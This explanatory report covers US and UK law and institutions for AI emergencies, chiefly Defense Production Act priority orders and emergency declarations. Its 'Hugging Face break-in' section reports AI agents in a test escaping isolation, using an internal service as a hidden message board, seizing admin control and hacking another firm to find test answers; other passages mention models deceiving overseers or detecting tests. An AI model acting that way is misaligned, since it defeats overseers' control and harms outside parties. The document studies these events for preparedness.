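# Legal and institutional preparedness for AI-related emergencies

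## What has to be ready before an AI emergency

Legal and institutional preparedness for AI-related emergencies means the laws, contracts, agencies and trained people that a government puts in place before a crisis so that it can respond within days by scaling up, sharing, redirecting or stopping an AI system or another critical technology. An AI-related emergency is a sudden, serious threat that an AI system causes or worsens, or that people can meet only by quickly scaling up AI or another technology. Most of the law involved is older than AI. The United States has the most developed law in this area, and its central statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA), dates from the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

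### Containing harm and scaling up

The definition covers two competing needs. One arises when an AI system is doing damage and the government has to find out what is happening and contain it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three such scenarios: a system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model), and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, some employees see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to call. All three scenarios were hypothetical when the paper came out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another organization's systems. Analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank,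 called this the first publicly known incident of its kind.

At other times the government wants more of a technology quickly. The threat may have nothing to do with AI. In the spring of 2020 it was a virus, and ventilators and masks were scarce. In other cases, attackers may use capable AI models to break into software, and defenders need equally capable models to find the vulnerabilities first.

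Containing harm mainly requires information and the authority to impose restrictions, while scaling up requires physical capacity, money and people, which a legal order alone cannot create. A single event can require both. If thieves copied the weights of a model that is good at hacking, officials would want to cut off the thieves' access to computing power and, in the same week, give the model to every hospital and water utility that could use it.

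### One request, followed through

Suppose officials ask a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to give defenders ten times more access to one of those models this week.

Something close to this has happened, at a slower pace. In early April 2026, the developer Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, under a program named Project Glasswing. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 2, the company began extending the program to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This expansion, which would roughly quadruple the number of participants, began about eight weeks after the program started, and the company undertook it voluntarily, without the use of emergency powers.

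**Chips.** How much computing the request needs depends on how much of the developer's capacity defenders already use. If they use 1%, ten times as much is 10%, and the company can free the other nine points the same afternoon by tightening limits on its ordinary customers. If they use 15%, ten times as much is 150%, which is more than the company has.

White House officials opposed adding some 70 companies to the Mythos program, partly because they thought Anthropic was short of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Within a week, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but usage and revenue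 had grown at a rate of 80 times a year, which had caused "difficulties with compute", Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because 70 vetted companies may add little load even when a developer's ordinary customers keep hitting their limits.

If the developer does need more chips, the wait depends on how it gets them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at about zero for renting less than $30 million of chips, half a year for buying up to $1 billion of chips, and one to two years for building a $3 billion data center. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Renting can be quick even at very large scale when the machines already exist. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, with access "within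 the month". Its other deals were slower. Amazon is to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and capacity from Google and Broadcom starts to arrive in 2027.

Whether anyone can spare a computing cluster like Colossus in the week of a crisis depends partly on luck. Amazon's cloud business has sold most of its large blocks of committed capacity through 2027, though it reserves some for on-demand customers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Some of those customers report trouble getting even ordinary machines. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported that production of Nvidia's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year. Yet by late November, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia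 Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A plan to rent computing power on the spot market would therefore have looked unworkable in September but fairly sensible two months later.

A new data center can't be built and connected to the grid in time to meet an emergency request for computing capacity within days. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell and a national average of four years for getting electricity. The biggest AI developers are faster than that average, and their largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In practice, the extra capacity has to come from data centers that are already running, so someone else has to stop using them.

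A model's weights can be copied quickly, but running the model well on unfamiliar chips is harder. Anthropic already runs Claude on three families of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it can use most of the chips a government might find for it. A developer tied to one family would need weeks of work from specialists. The government has few to lend because, according to CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies. Each new site that holds the weights is also another place they could be stolen from. Wasil and colleagues want protections in place before a sufficiently capable model exists, because a theft could badly weaken any later response.

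**Vetting.** Because a hacking tool is dangerous in the wrong hands, each new Glasswing member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Where the work involves classified information, the people doing it also need government security clearances, which commonly take months. One way to reduce the wait is to offer the model inside products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, and never let the user instruct the model directly. Anthropic started doing this in August with the successor model, Mythos 5, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk. Such a product can reach thousands of users quickly once it exists, but this one arrived more than four months after the program began.

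In an emergency, a federal agency may be unable to spend money as quickly as a company can. The stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, 2026 bars the Defense Department from starting new production or raising production rates above the previous year's, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Ordering more of a service under an existing contract is usually far easier than starting a new program, so agencies have good reason to put contracts in place beforehand.

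**Permission** costs nothing to produce, but it still took weeks in 2026. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that federal agencies that wanted to use Mythos first had to ask the White House budget office for permission, and the office answered that it was looking into the matter. Anthropic was in a feud with the Pentagon at the time. Officials could have settled in advance who decides such requests and by when.

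If all of this goes well, defenders will have ten times the access and perhaps ten times as many flaws to check, report and repair. Anthropic says this work is now the bottleneck. Extra computing helps a little, since the model can draft patches, but a hospital that cannot install them is no safer.

### Contract, statute and emergency power

Everything in the Glasswing story depended on the company's consent. Governments have three ways to get a private firm to act, which differ in how much consent they require.

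A contract between the government and a firm has to be fully agreed before an emergency, because a government that negotiates during a crisis has little leverage over the price or the terms. Once the firm has signed, the government can enforce both.

A statute can bind a firm without its consent. The legislature defines the power in advance, along with its trigger, which is the legal condition or formal finding required before officials may use it. Some triggers can be met without a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require firms to put government orders first whenever the president thinks it necessary or appropriate for the national defense, although a pending bill would limit this power to declared emergencies and disasters.

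Some statutes also grant emergency powers, but these can be used only after someone declares an emergency. The main American example in economic matters is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over transactions with foreign persons once he has declared a national emergency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that the act could cover foreign customers of American data centers, but notes that maintaining a permanent "emergency" for routine oversight would be awkward. The act is little help with the request above, because the developer and most of the defenders are American. The DPA is the relevant statute there.

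### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 with seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, ending the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit. Most provisions of the remaining three titles expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them.

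Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president require a firm to accept certain contracts and fill them ahead of its other customers' orders. The government does this by putting a rating on the order. The title also covers allocation, the division of a scarce good among its users, but sets a stricter test for it. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without a significant dislocation of the civilian market. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition of Title I generally, but section 101(b) of the act ties them to control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. For the request for defenders, Title I could give them computing ahead of other customers, but it could not increase the total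 supply.

Title III pays for new capacity. It authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for firms in the United States and Canada and, in certain circumstances, Britain and Australia. The money comes from the DPA Fund, and Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020. Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, but the president can waive that rule in a national emergency or on finding that the shortfall would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents use the waiver with some regularity. In October 2026 the administration planned to provide up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding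 to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Title III could also pay for chip factories or data centers that would be ready for a later emergency.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains definitions and various other powers. The president can demand information from firms, though the maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is small for a frontier developer. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements, which give competing companies an antitrust defense when they cooperate in a crisis, and form a reserve of industry experts who can be called into government service. Brown (2020), in *The Defense Production Act and the Failure to Prepare for Catastrophic Incidents*, found that these tools had been badly neglected. When COVID-19 arrived, only two shipping programs were using voluntary agreements, and no agency had an expert reserve.

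All three titles depend on the phrase "national defense", which this statute defines broadly. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries and foreign infrastructure, emergency preparedness under the main disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The definition does not mention AI, but defending hospitals and water systems against cyberattack fits under critical infrastructure. As an example of how broadly the phrase can be applied, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that in October the president formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk.

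The Defense Production Act (DPA) has a broad purpose, but it is about securing supplies and does not make every emergency measure lawful. Critics quoted in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argue that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI misused the act as a basis for regulating models, and the paper concludes that Congress would need to pass new legislation to regulate broadly what models can do. The DPA is therefore much better suited to increasing supply than to containing harm, and none of its three titles clearly authorizes officials to shut down a dangerous model.

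Presidents rarely exercise these powers themselves. Executive Order 13603, from 2012, divides Title I authority among six departments by type of resource: Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has water, and Commerce has everything else. Commerce is therefore responsible for chips and cloud computing, but Energy is responsible for the electricity that runs them, so at least two departments would have to handle the request for defenders. Title III authority is also spread across departments. Defense administers most of the money and its secretary manages the DPA Fund, but only the president can make the formal finding required before a purchase or subsidy, unless he waives that requirement.

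An agency can hold a delegated power without being ready to use it. Congress told the six departments to write rules for their Title I powers by July 2010. Transportation finished in 2012 and Health and Human Services in 2015, while Defense still had no rule for water in 2020. Brown, who helped draft the Transportation rule, describes the finished rules as little more than copies of a 1984 Commerce Department rule. Congress created an interagency DPA Committee in 2009 to coordinate this work, but the committee has never had an executive director.

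### The tools and who pays for them

| Tool | What it compels or buys | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Compels a supplier to fill a government-backed order first | The buyer pays for the goods; other customers bear the delay |
| Allocation | Compels a set division of a scarce good, service or facility | Users pay for their share; those left short bear the loss |
| Requisition | Compels an owner to give up property or its use | The state, through compensation |
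| Voluntary agreement | Compels nothing; gives cooperating competitors an antitrust defense | Mostly the firms |
| Advance purchase contract | Buys a product before it exists or before anyone needs it | The government, sometimes for goods it never uses |
| Reserved capacity | Buys a claim on production or computing kept available | The government, through a standing fee |
| Compulsory licence | Compels an owner to let others use protected technology | The state or the licensed user, through a royalty |
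| Emergency approval | Compels nothing; permits use before ordinary approval | The maker pays for testing; users carry more of the risk |
| Public-private partnership | Buys a lasting share in a project's output, information or control | Government and firms together |
| Stop order | Compels a firm to suspend or restrict an AI system or access to it | Usually the firm and its customers, through lost use |
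| Surge staff | Buys the time of experts cleared and contracted in advance | The government, or an employer that lends them |

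## What counts as an AI emergency and who can declare one

Governments cannot use most of the compulsory tools in that table until an official declares an emergency or makes a formal finding. None of the main emergency laws in the United States or Britain mentions AI, so officials would have to fit an AI crisis into language that legislators wrote with wars, floods and epidemics in mind.

In law, an emergency is a situation serious and urgent enough to give the government powers it doesn't normally have. Some statutes describe the situation, so a court can ask whether it existed. Others name an official and let that person judge whether there is an emergency.

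A declared emergency is a public act that can make powers under many statutes available at once, usually for a limited time. A finding is an official's statement that the facts meet the conditions of a single statute, and it makes only that statute's powers available. President Trump's October determination about energy shortfalls was a finding under the DPA. A capability threshold is a test result that someone has agreed in advance to treat as a reason to act, such as a model breaking into a well-defended company network without help. Crossing the threshold gives the government no new power unless a statute or contract grants it.

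The president doesn't always have to declare an emergency to use the Defense Production Act. When President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models, some critics objected that AI was not a "national emergency". *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research group LawAI, calls that argument legally dubious. The provision Biden appears to have relied on lets the president demand information whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for administering the act.

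### The American routes

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone decides whether to declare a national emergency. The act does not define the term or set a standard of evidence, but it requires a formal declaration that names the statutes the president means to use, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents usually do. More than 40 were in force in 2024, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

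On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared another national emergency to secure the bulk-power system (the country's large power plants and high-voltage lines), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He could declare one for AI at any time. Opponents could then sue. States and advocacy groups sued over the southern border wall, arguing that no emergency existed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019).

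The effect of an emergency declaration depends on which statutes it activates. The most useful one for AI is probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A foreign spy copying model weights would meet that requirement, but a model that goes wrong in a Texas data center with no foreign involvement would not.

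Under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, the president can declare an "emergency" or a "major disaster" to send federal money, equipment and staff to places that need them. An emergency is any occasion when the president determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster declaration unlocks more aid, but the president can make one only if a governor or tribal leader asks, whereas he can declare some emergencies on his own, according to FEMA's *Stafford Act: Definitions of Emergency and Major Disaster*.

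A major disaster must also be a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2017) suggests that an attack without fire or explosion would not count. A cyberattack that shuts down a city's water pumps might therefore be an emergency but not a major disaster. Presidents can interpret these terms broadly, however, as President Trump did in 2020 when he approved major disaster declarations for every state because of COVID-19. The Stafford Act sets no fixed end date for a declaration, and FEMA closed the COVID-19 incident period only in May 2023. In an AI crisis, the act's larger limitation is that it funds relief but gives officials no authority over AI developers.

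The health secretary can declare a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. After consulting health officials, the secretary must determine that a disease or disorder presents an emergency, or that one exists for some other reason, such as a bioterrorist attack. The declaration lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. This power suits an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, but it would do little about the model. It can cover slow problems as well as sudden ones. For example, the health department declared a public health emergency over opioids in 2017 and then renewed it for years.

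DPA findings are the easiest to make, and a priority order requires little more than the judgment of the president or an official using his delegated power. Guidance from the interagency DPA Committee, quoted by LawAI, lists cyberattacks and pandemics among the threats that justify using priorities and allocations. The act sets no general expiry date for findings, but the powers end if Congress lets the act lapse. The pending bill to limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters would remove the easiest way to act on a threat before it hurts anyone.

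### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency more strictly, as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. It has a closed list of what counts as damage to human welfare: death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. A large AI-driven cyberattack would easily qualify. The event can also take place outside the United Kingdom, which matters because the most capable models are mostly American.

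Three more conditions then apply: the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it; and the need for them is urgent. If all three are met, the King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister does if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do nearly anything an act of Parliament can, including requisition property, provided they are proportionate. They lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones, and they lapse sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them.

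Ministers did not use the emergency powers in the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 even for COVID-19. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the act. Some lawyers disagreed. If he was right, the act is poorly suited to AI dangers that experts have described for years.

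### Five hard cases

The table applies these laws to five situations, two of which happened in 2026. No court has ruled on any of the five situations, so the entries are judgments about how the statutes would apply.

| Case | United States | United Kingdom | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Yes, if the thief is foreign; a DPA finding is possible either way | Yes, if serious disruption is about to follow | Prompt notice of the theft |
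| An unreleased model crosses a danger threshold but harms nobody | The president could declare an emergency, but few clear powers would follow | Doubtful, because no damage may be about to occur | Independent proof of the test result |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A poor fit: no foreign threat and no disaster | No, because the damage was too small | A rule inside the company for stopping the test |
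| AI companies find weaknesses in cryptography | Possible but unnecessary | Doubtful, if officials see no immediate threat | Money and staff to replace old systems |
| People slowly lose control of AI, with no single event | Possible at any time, but no date stands out | Very hard to show urgency | Agreed measures of how much control remains |

The United States may not need a new emergency declaration to respond to the theft of AI model weights. President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad in 2015, and his successors kept renewing it, so the government could quickly sanction a foreign thief. But sanctions would not get the weights back, and officials would first have to learn of the theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a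 theft of weights counts only when it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the thieves could have made any number of copies.

The unreleased model is a harder case because the evidence is a test result that the developer usually holds. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), but the process is voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). A review tied to release can also miss models that a company keeps for itself, such as the prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI never intended to release.

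### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and from May some agents used it to leave notes for one another.

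On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network scanning. They traced it to a test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other systems. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 4, the service crashed under the agents' activity, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff then took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on July 7.

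The next day agents found another way through the service and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. They collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, then used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to compromise parts of the platform between July 11 and 13. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Agents coordinated the hack over several days on the message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

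Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says it discovered suspicious activity on July 19. Reuters' sources said OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's post, according to Paganini's (2026) *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

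An emergency declaration would have done little on any of these dates. In June, only OpenAI had the evidence. By the time Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, it was over, and for several days after that nobody could have told the government which company to contact.

A stopping rule inside OpenAI had a better chance of working. If the company had decided beforehand to end any test in which an agent got into a system it had no permission to use, the staff on call would have had much less to decide on June 27. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But stopping alone might only have delayed the break-in, because OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July and the agents reached the internet the day after it resumed them. The company also needed a rule for when it was safe to restart.

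### The cryptography warning

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by one of its models, on lattice cryptography. Some of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers are based on this family of methods. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

On December 2, three US agencies disclosed in a joint statement on the National Security Agency's website that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a fast upgrade. They did not say which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Britain's cybersecurity agency has since said that Anthropic's published work is separate from these discoveries (The Record, 2026, *UK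 cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Outside experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

Emergency law handles this situation badly because delay causes the damage. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A secret sent over an old system today may therefore be exposed even if a working attack is years away. Yet a minister who had just told the public that there was no immediate threat would struggle to argue that an emergency was about to occur.

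A president could declare an emergency, but the declaration would not itself update any software. President Trump used an ordinary executive order in June. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for different parts of their most important systems. The NSA has since told operators of classified and military networks to speed up immediately. Most banks and hospitals are under no such order. To make them move faster, the government would need money, technicians and perhaps priority for scarce equipment. The DPA could provide that priority, given a finding about critical infrastructure.

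### Losing control without an event

A slow loss of control fits the definition of an emergency least well. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, AI first makes a company's research two or three times faster, and later about ten times faster. Scientists no longer fully understand the safety ideas the system suggests, and tests show that it is close to being able to deceive its overseers. Each step looks only somewhat worse than the one before.

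American law does not strictly require a sudden event to declare a national emergency. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. But when a danger builds gradually, a president has no more reason to act on one day than on the day before, while the companies involved have a strong reason to ask for another month. A threshold that everyone accepted beforehand would help more here than in any of the other cases, because no single event shows when to act.

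### Fixing triggers in advance

Agreeing on triggers beforehand saves time because officials do not have to argue about whether a situation is bad enough to act on while it is getting worse. Companies also have less at stake in the debate at that point, since none yet knows whether it will be the one that has to stop. Wasil and colleagues want the government's response plans to specify "red-lines" or "triggers" that would activate the plans.

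Several frontier developers have already adopted "if-then commitments" to take certain protective measures if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that these commitments don't require anyone to forecast when a model will gain that ability. But the published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

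Critics of fixed triggers reply that AI is too unpredictable to set them well in advance. Even a trigger with no set date works only if someone has guessed which ability to test for. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ enormously, and new abilities can appear abruptly. Governments have guessed wrong about much more familiar threats. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested, which would make the result hard to trust.

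British risk planning relies heavily on forecasts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose officials think an AI disaster is impossible for two years and has a 5% chance of happening in each year after that. It would have about a one in three chance of happening within ten years, but the assessment would leave it out.

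Mengesha and colleagues take these cut-offs from sources published in 2018 and 2021, and the method has since changed somewhat. The 2023 public risk register used five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two years for malicious acts, so the two-year limit would still apply to the theft of model weights. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure, rather than an acute one that could strike on a particular day. Mengesha and colleagues would rather start from what the government must be able to do in many different crises, whatever their likelihood.

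The unpredictability of AI is a good argument against triggers with drastic automatic effects, but a much weaker one against triggers that only start a process. A false alarm does little harm if crossing a threshold obliges a developer to call a named official within the hour, preserve its records and pause one experiment for a day. Mistakenly cutting off a product that millions of people use could do far more harm, so an official should have to decide that on the facts. Governments would still need a broad power like the National Emergencies Act for dangers that nobody thought to list.

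## Priority orders for chips, computing and AI services

Once an official has made the finding that the Defense Production Act requires, the quickest way to use the act is to issue a priority order, also called a rated order. American officials have plenty of practice with these, since the Pentagon issues roughly 300,000 a year, mostly for military hardware. The Commerce Department runs the system that governs them, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which covers chips, servers and data centers as well as aircraft parts.

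### Who can rate an order

Before anyone rates an order, a cabinet secretary must determine in writing that the program it supports promotes the national defense. The secretary of defense decides for military programs and the secretary of energy for energy programs. The secretary of homeland security decides for all other programs, which would include one to protect hospitals from a cyberattack.

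Commerce controls who may put a rating on an order. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), Commerce has given standing permission to the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and to the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the whole government. A hospital can't rate its own order for computing time unless Commerce or one of these agencies authorizes it. With thousands of hospitals to protect, it would be much simpler for one agency to buy for them all.

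The Energy Department runs a separate system for electricity. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump also let the Interior Department use certain energy powers independently. An agency that needs both servers and extra electricity to run them may therefore have to deal with three departments.

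Every rating starts with DO or DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. Orders with the same symbol rank equally. The code after the symbol only identifies the program, so an order marked DO-A1, for military aircraft, has no advantage over one marked DO-A7, for military electronics. Commerce can issue a directive that outranks a DX order, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016).

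### What the supplier has to do

A valid rated order contains the rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. The delivery date must be specific, so "immediately" and "as soon as possible", which a hurried official might write, don't count. If any of the four elements is missing, the order is unrated. A supplier that still gives it priority has no legal protection against its other customers, according to a guide from the Department of Commerce (2025).

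A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). That is much too slow for a crisis that may be over in a week. If the order is for emergency preparedness and includes an extra sentence saying so, the buyer can require an answer within six hours when the hazard has occurred, or 12 hours when it is imminent. The Energy Department's equivalent sentence allows two days after a hazard has occurred, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). A data center could therefore have to agree to a job more than a day before its power supplier had to say whether it could provide the electricity.

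A supplier can't refuse a rated order just because it is fully booked. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject the order but offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't cite unrated or lower-rated work as the reason for the delay. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with a rated order it has already accepted. It may reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply.

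The supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, and it doesn't have to charge less. If it needs parts, it must put the same rating on its own orders for them. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must use DO-A3 to buy the semiconductors. The chip supplier then does the same with its own suppliers. Companies may leave the rating off orders below $125,000, or below half the government's limit for simplified purchasing if that is higher.

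Willfully breaking these rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The possibility of prison is a more serious threat than the fine, which is trivial for a cloud company. The government can also ask a court to order the supplier to comply.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against claims* (2025) protects a supplier from liability for damages that result from following the rules, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, when military work had taken precedence, and won about $24.5 million from a jury. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976, partly because of the DPA. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that the act protects contractors from liability but doesn't make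 the government reimburse their losses. The section of the DPA that provides this protection has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it would survive a lapse in the rest of the act.

### A fully booked data center

The following example uses invented numbers. An operator has 1,000 servers, which it rents for $200 each per day. An AI lab has booked 600 of them and a bank the other 400, both for days 1 to 30. Each job runs only on the number of servers it was designed for, and nobody has booked the servers after day 30.

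On day 1, the Department of Homeland Security places a DO order for 400 servers for ten days to search hospital software for flaws, with the work due by the end of day 20. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* (2026), the operator has to change its schedule only as far as needed to meet that date. The bank's job can therefore keep running through day 10, and the operator then pauses it for ten days.

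On day 15, the Pentagon places a DX order for all 1,000 servers for five days, due at the end of day 20. The operator accepts within hours. It stops both the lab's job and the half-finished hospital work, and must immediately give Homeland Security a new date. When the Pentagon's work ends, the hospital work resumes before the bank's.

| Job | Servers | Finish as first booked | Finish after the DO order | Finish after the DX order |
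|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab, unrated | 600 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 35 |
| Bank, unrated | 400 | Day 30 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| Homeland Security, DO | 400 | None | Day 20 | Day 25 |
| Pentagon, DX | 1,000 | None | None | Day 20 |

The two agencies together pay the ordinary price of $1.8 million for 9,000 server-days, of which 6,000 come from the bank and 3,000 from the lab. If each day of delay costs the bank $50,000, it loses $750,000 and can't recover the money from the operator. The operator loses little, since it is paid for every day its servers run. The hospitals are also worse off, because they wait five more days to learn about their flaws.

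The rules don't rank unrated customers against each other, so the operator could have paused the lab's job on day 11 instead of the bank's, although that would have left 200 servers idle. Rated work also takes priority even when the work it displaces is more important, so the operator could have paused an ambulance service's job too. A company facing exceptional hardship can ask Commerce for an exception, but it generally has to comply while it waits for an answer.

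### Which AI resources a rating can reach

None of these rules mentions AI, but their definitions are broad. "Facilities" include nearly all buildings and services related to their use, which clearly covers renting servers in a data center. "Services" include any effort needed for a national defense program, which probably covers access to an AI model.

Agencies can't assign priority ratings to employment contracts, so a priority order can't take engineers away from another employer. Some communications services fall under a different executive order, so network connections might need separate arrangements.

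An AI developer could also use the grounds for refusing an order. If it requires every customer to pass a security check, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, it could reject a buyer that won't take one. If it has never offered a model with its safeguards removed, it could argue that it doesn't supply that service. A priority rating doesn't settle whether officials could demand different contract terms anyway, which is a question about compelled supply.

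A company that gets a rated order can normally use the rating to buy what goes into the product. But it needs specific permission to use the rating for production equipment, which the regulations define as capital equipment that costs at least $2,500 and lasts more than a year. AI servers meet this definition, so a data-center operator with a rated order for computing has to apply for permission to use the rating to buy more servers, or the government has to order the servers itself.

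Agencies can do some of the paperwork in advance by signing a standing contract that carries a rating but has no fixed delivery dates. When they need something, they send the supplier a purchase order with delivery dates, which is rated from the day the supplier receives it.

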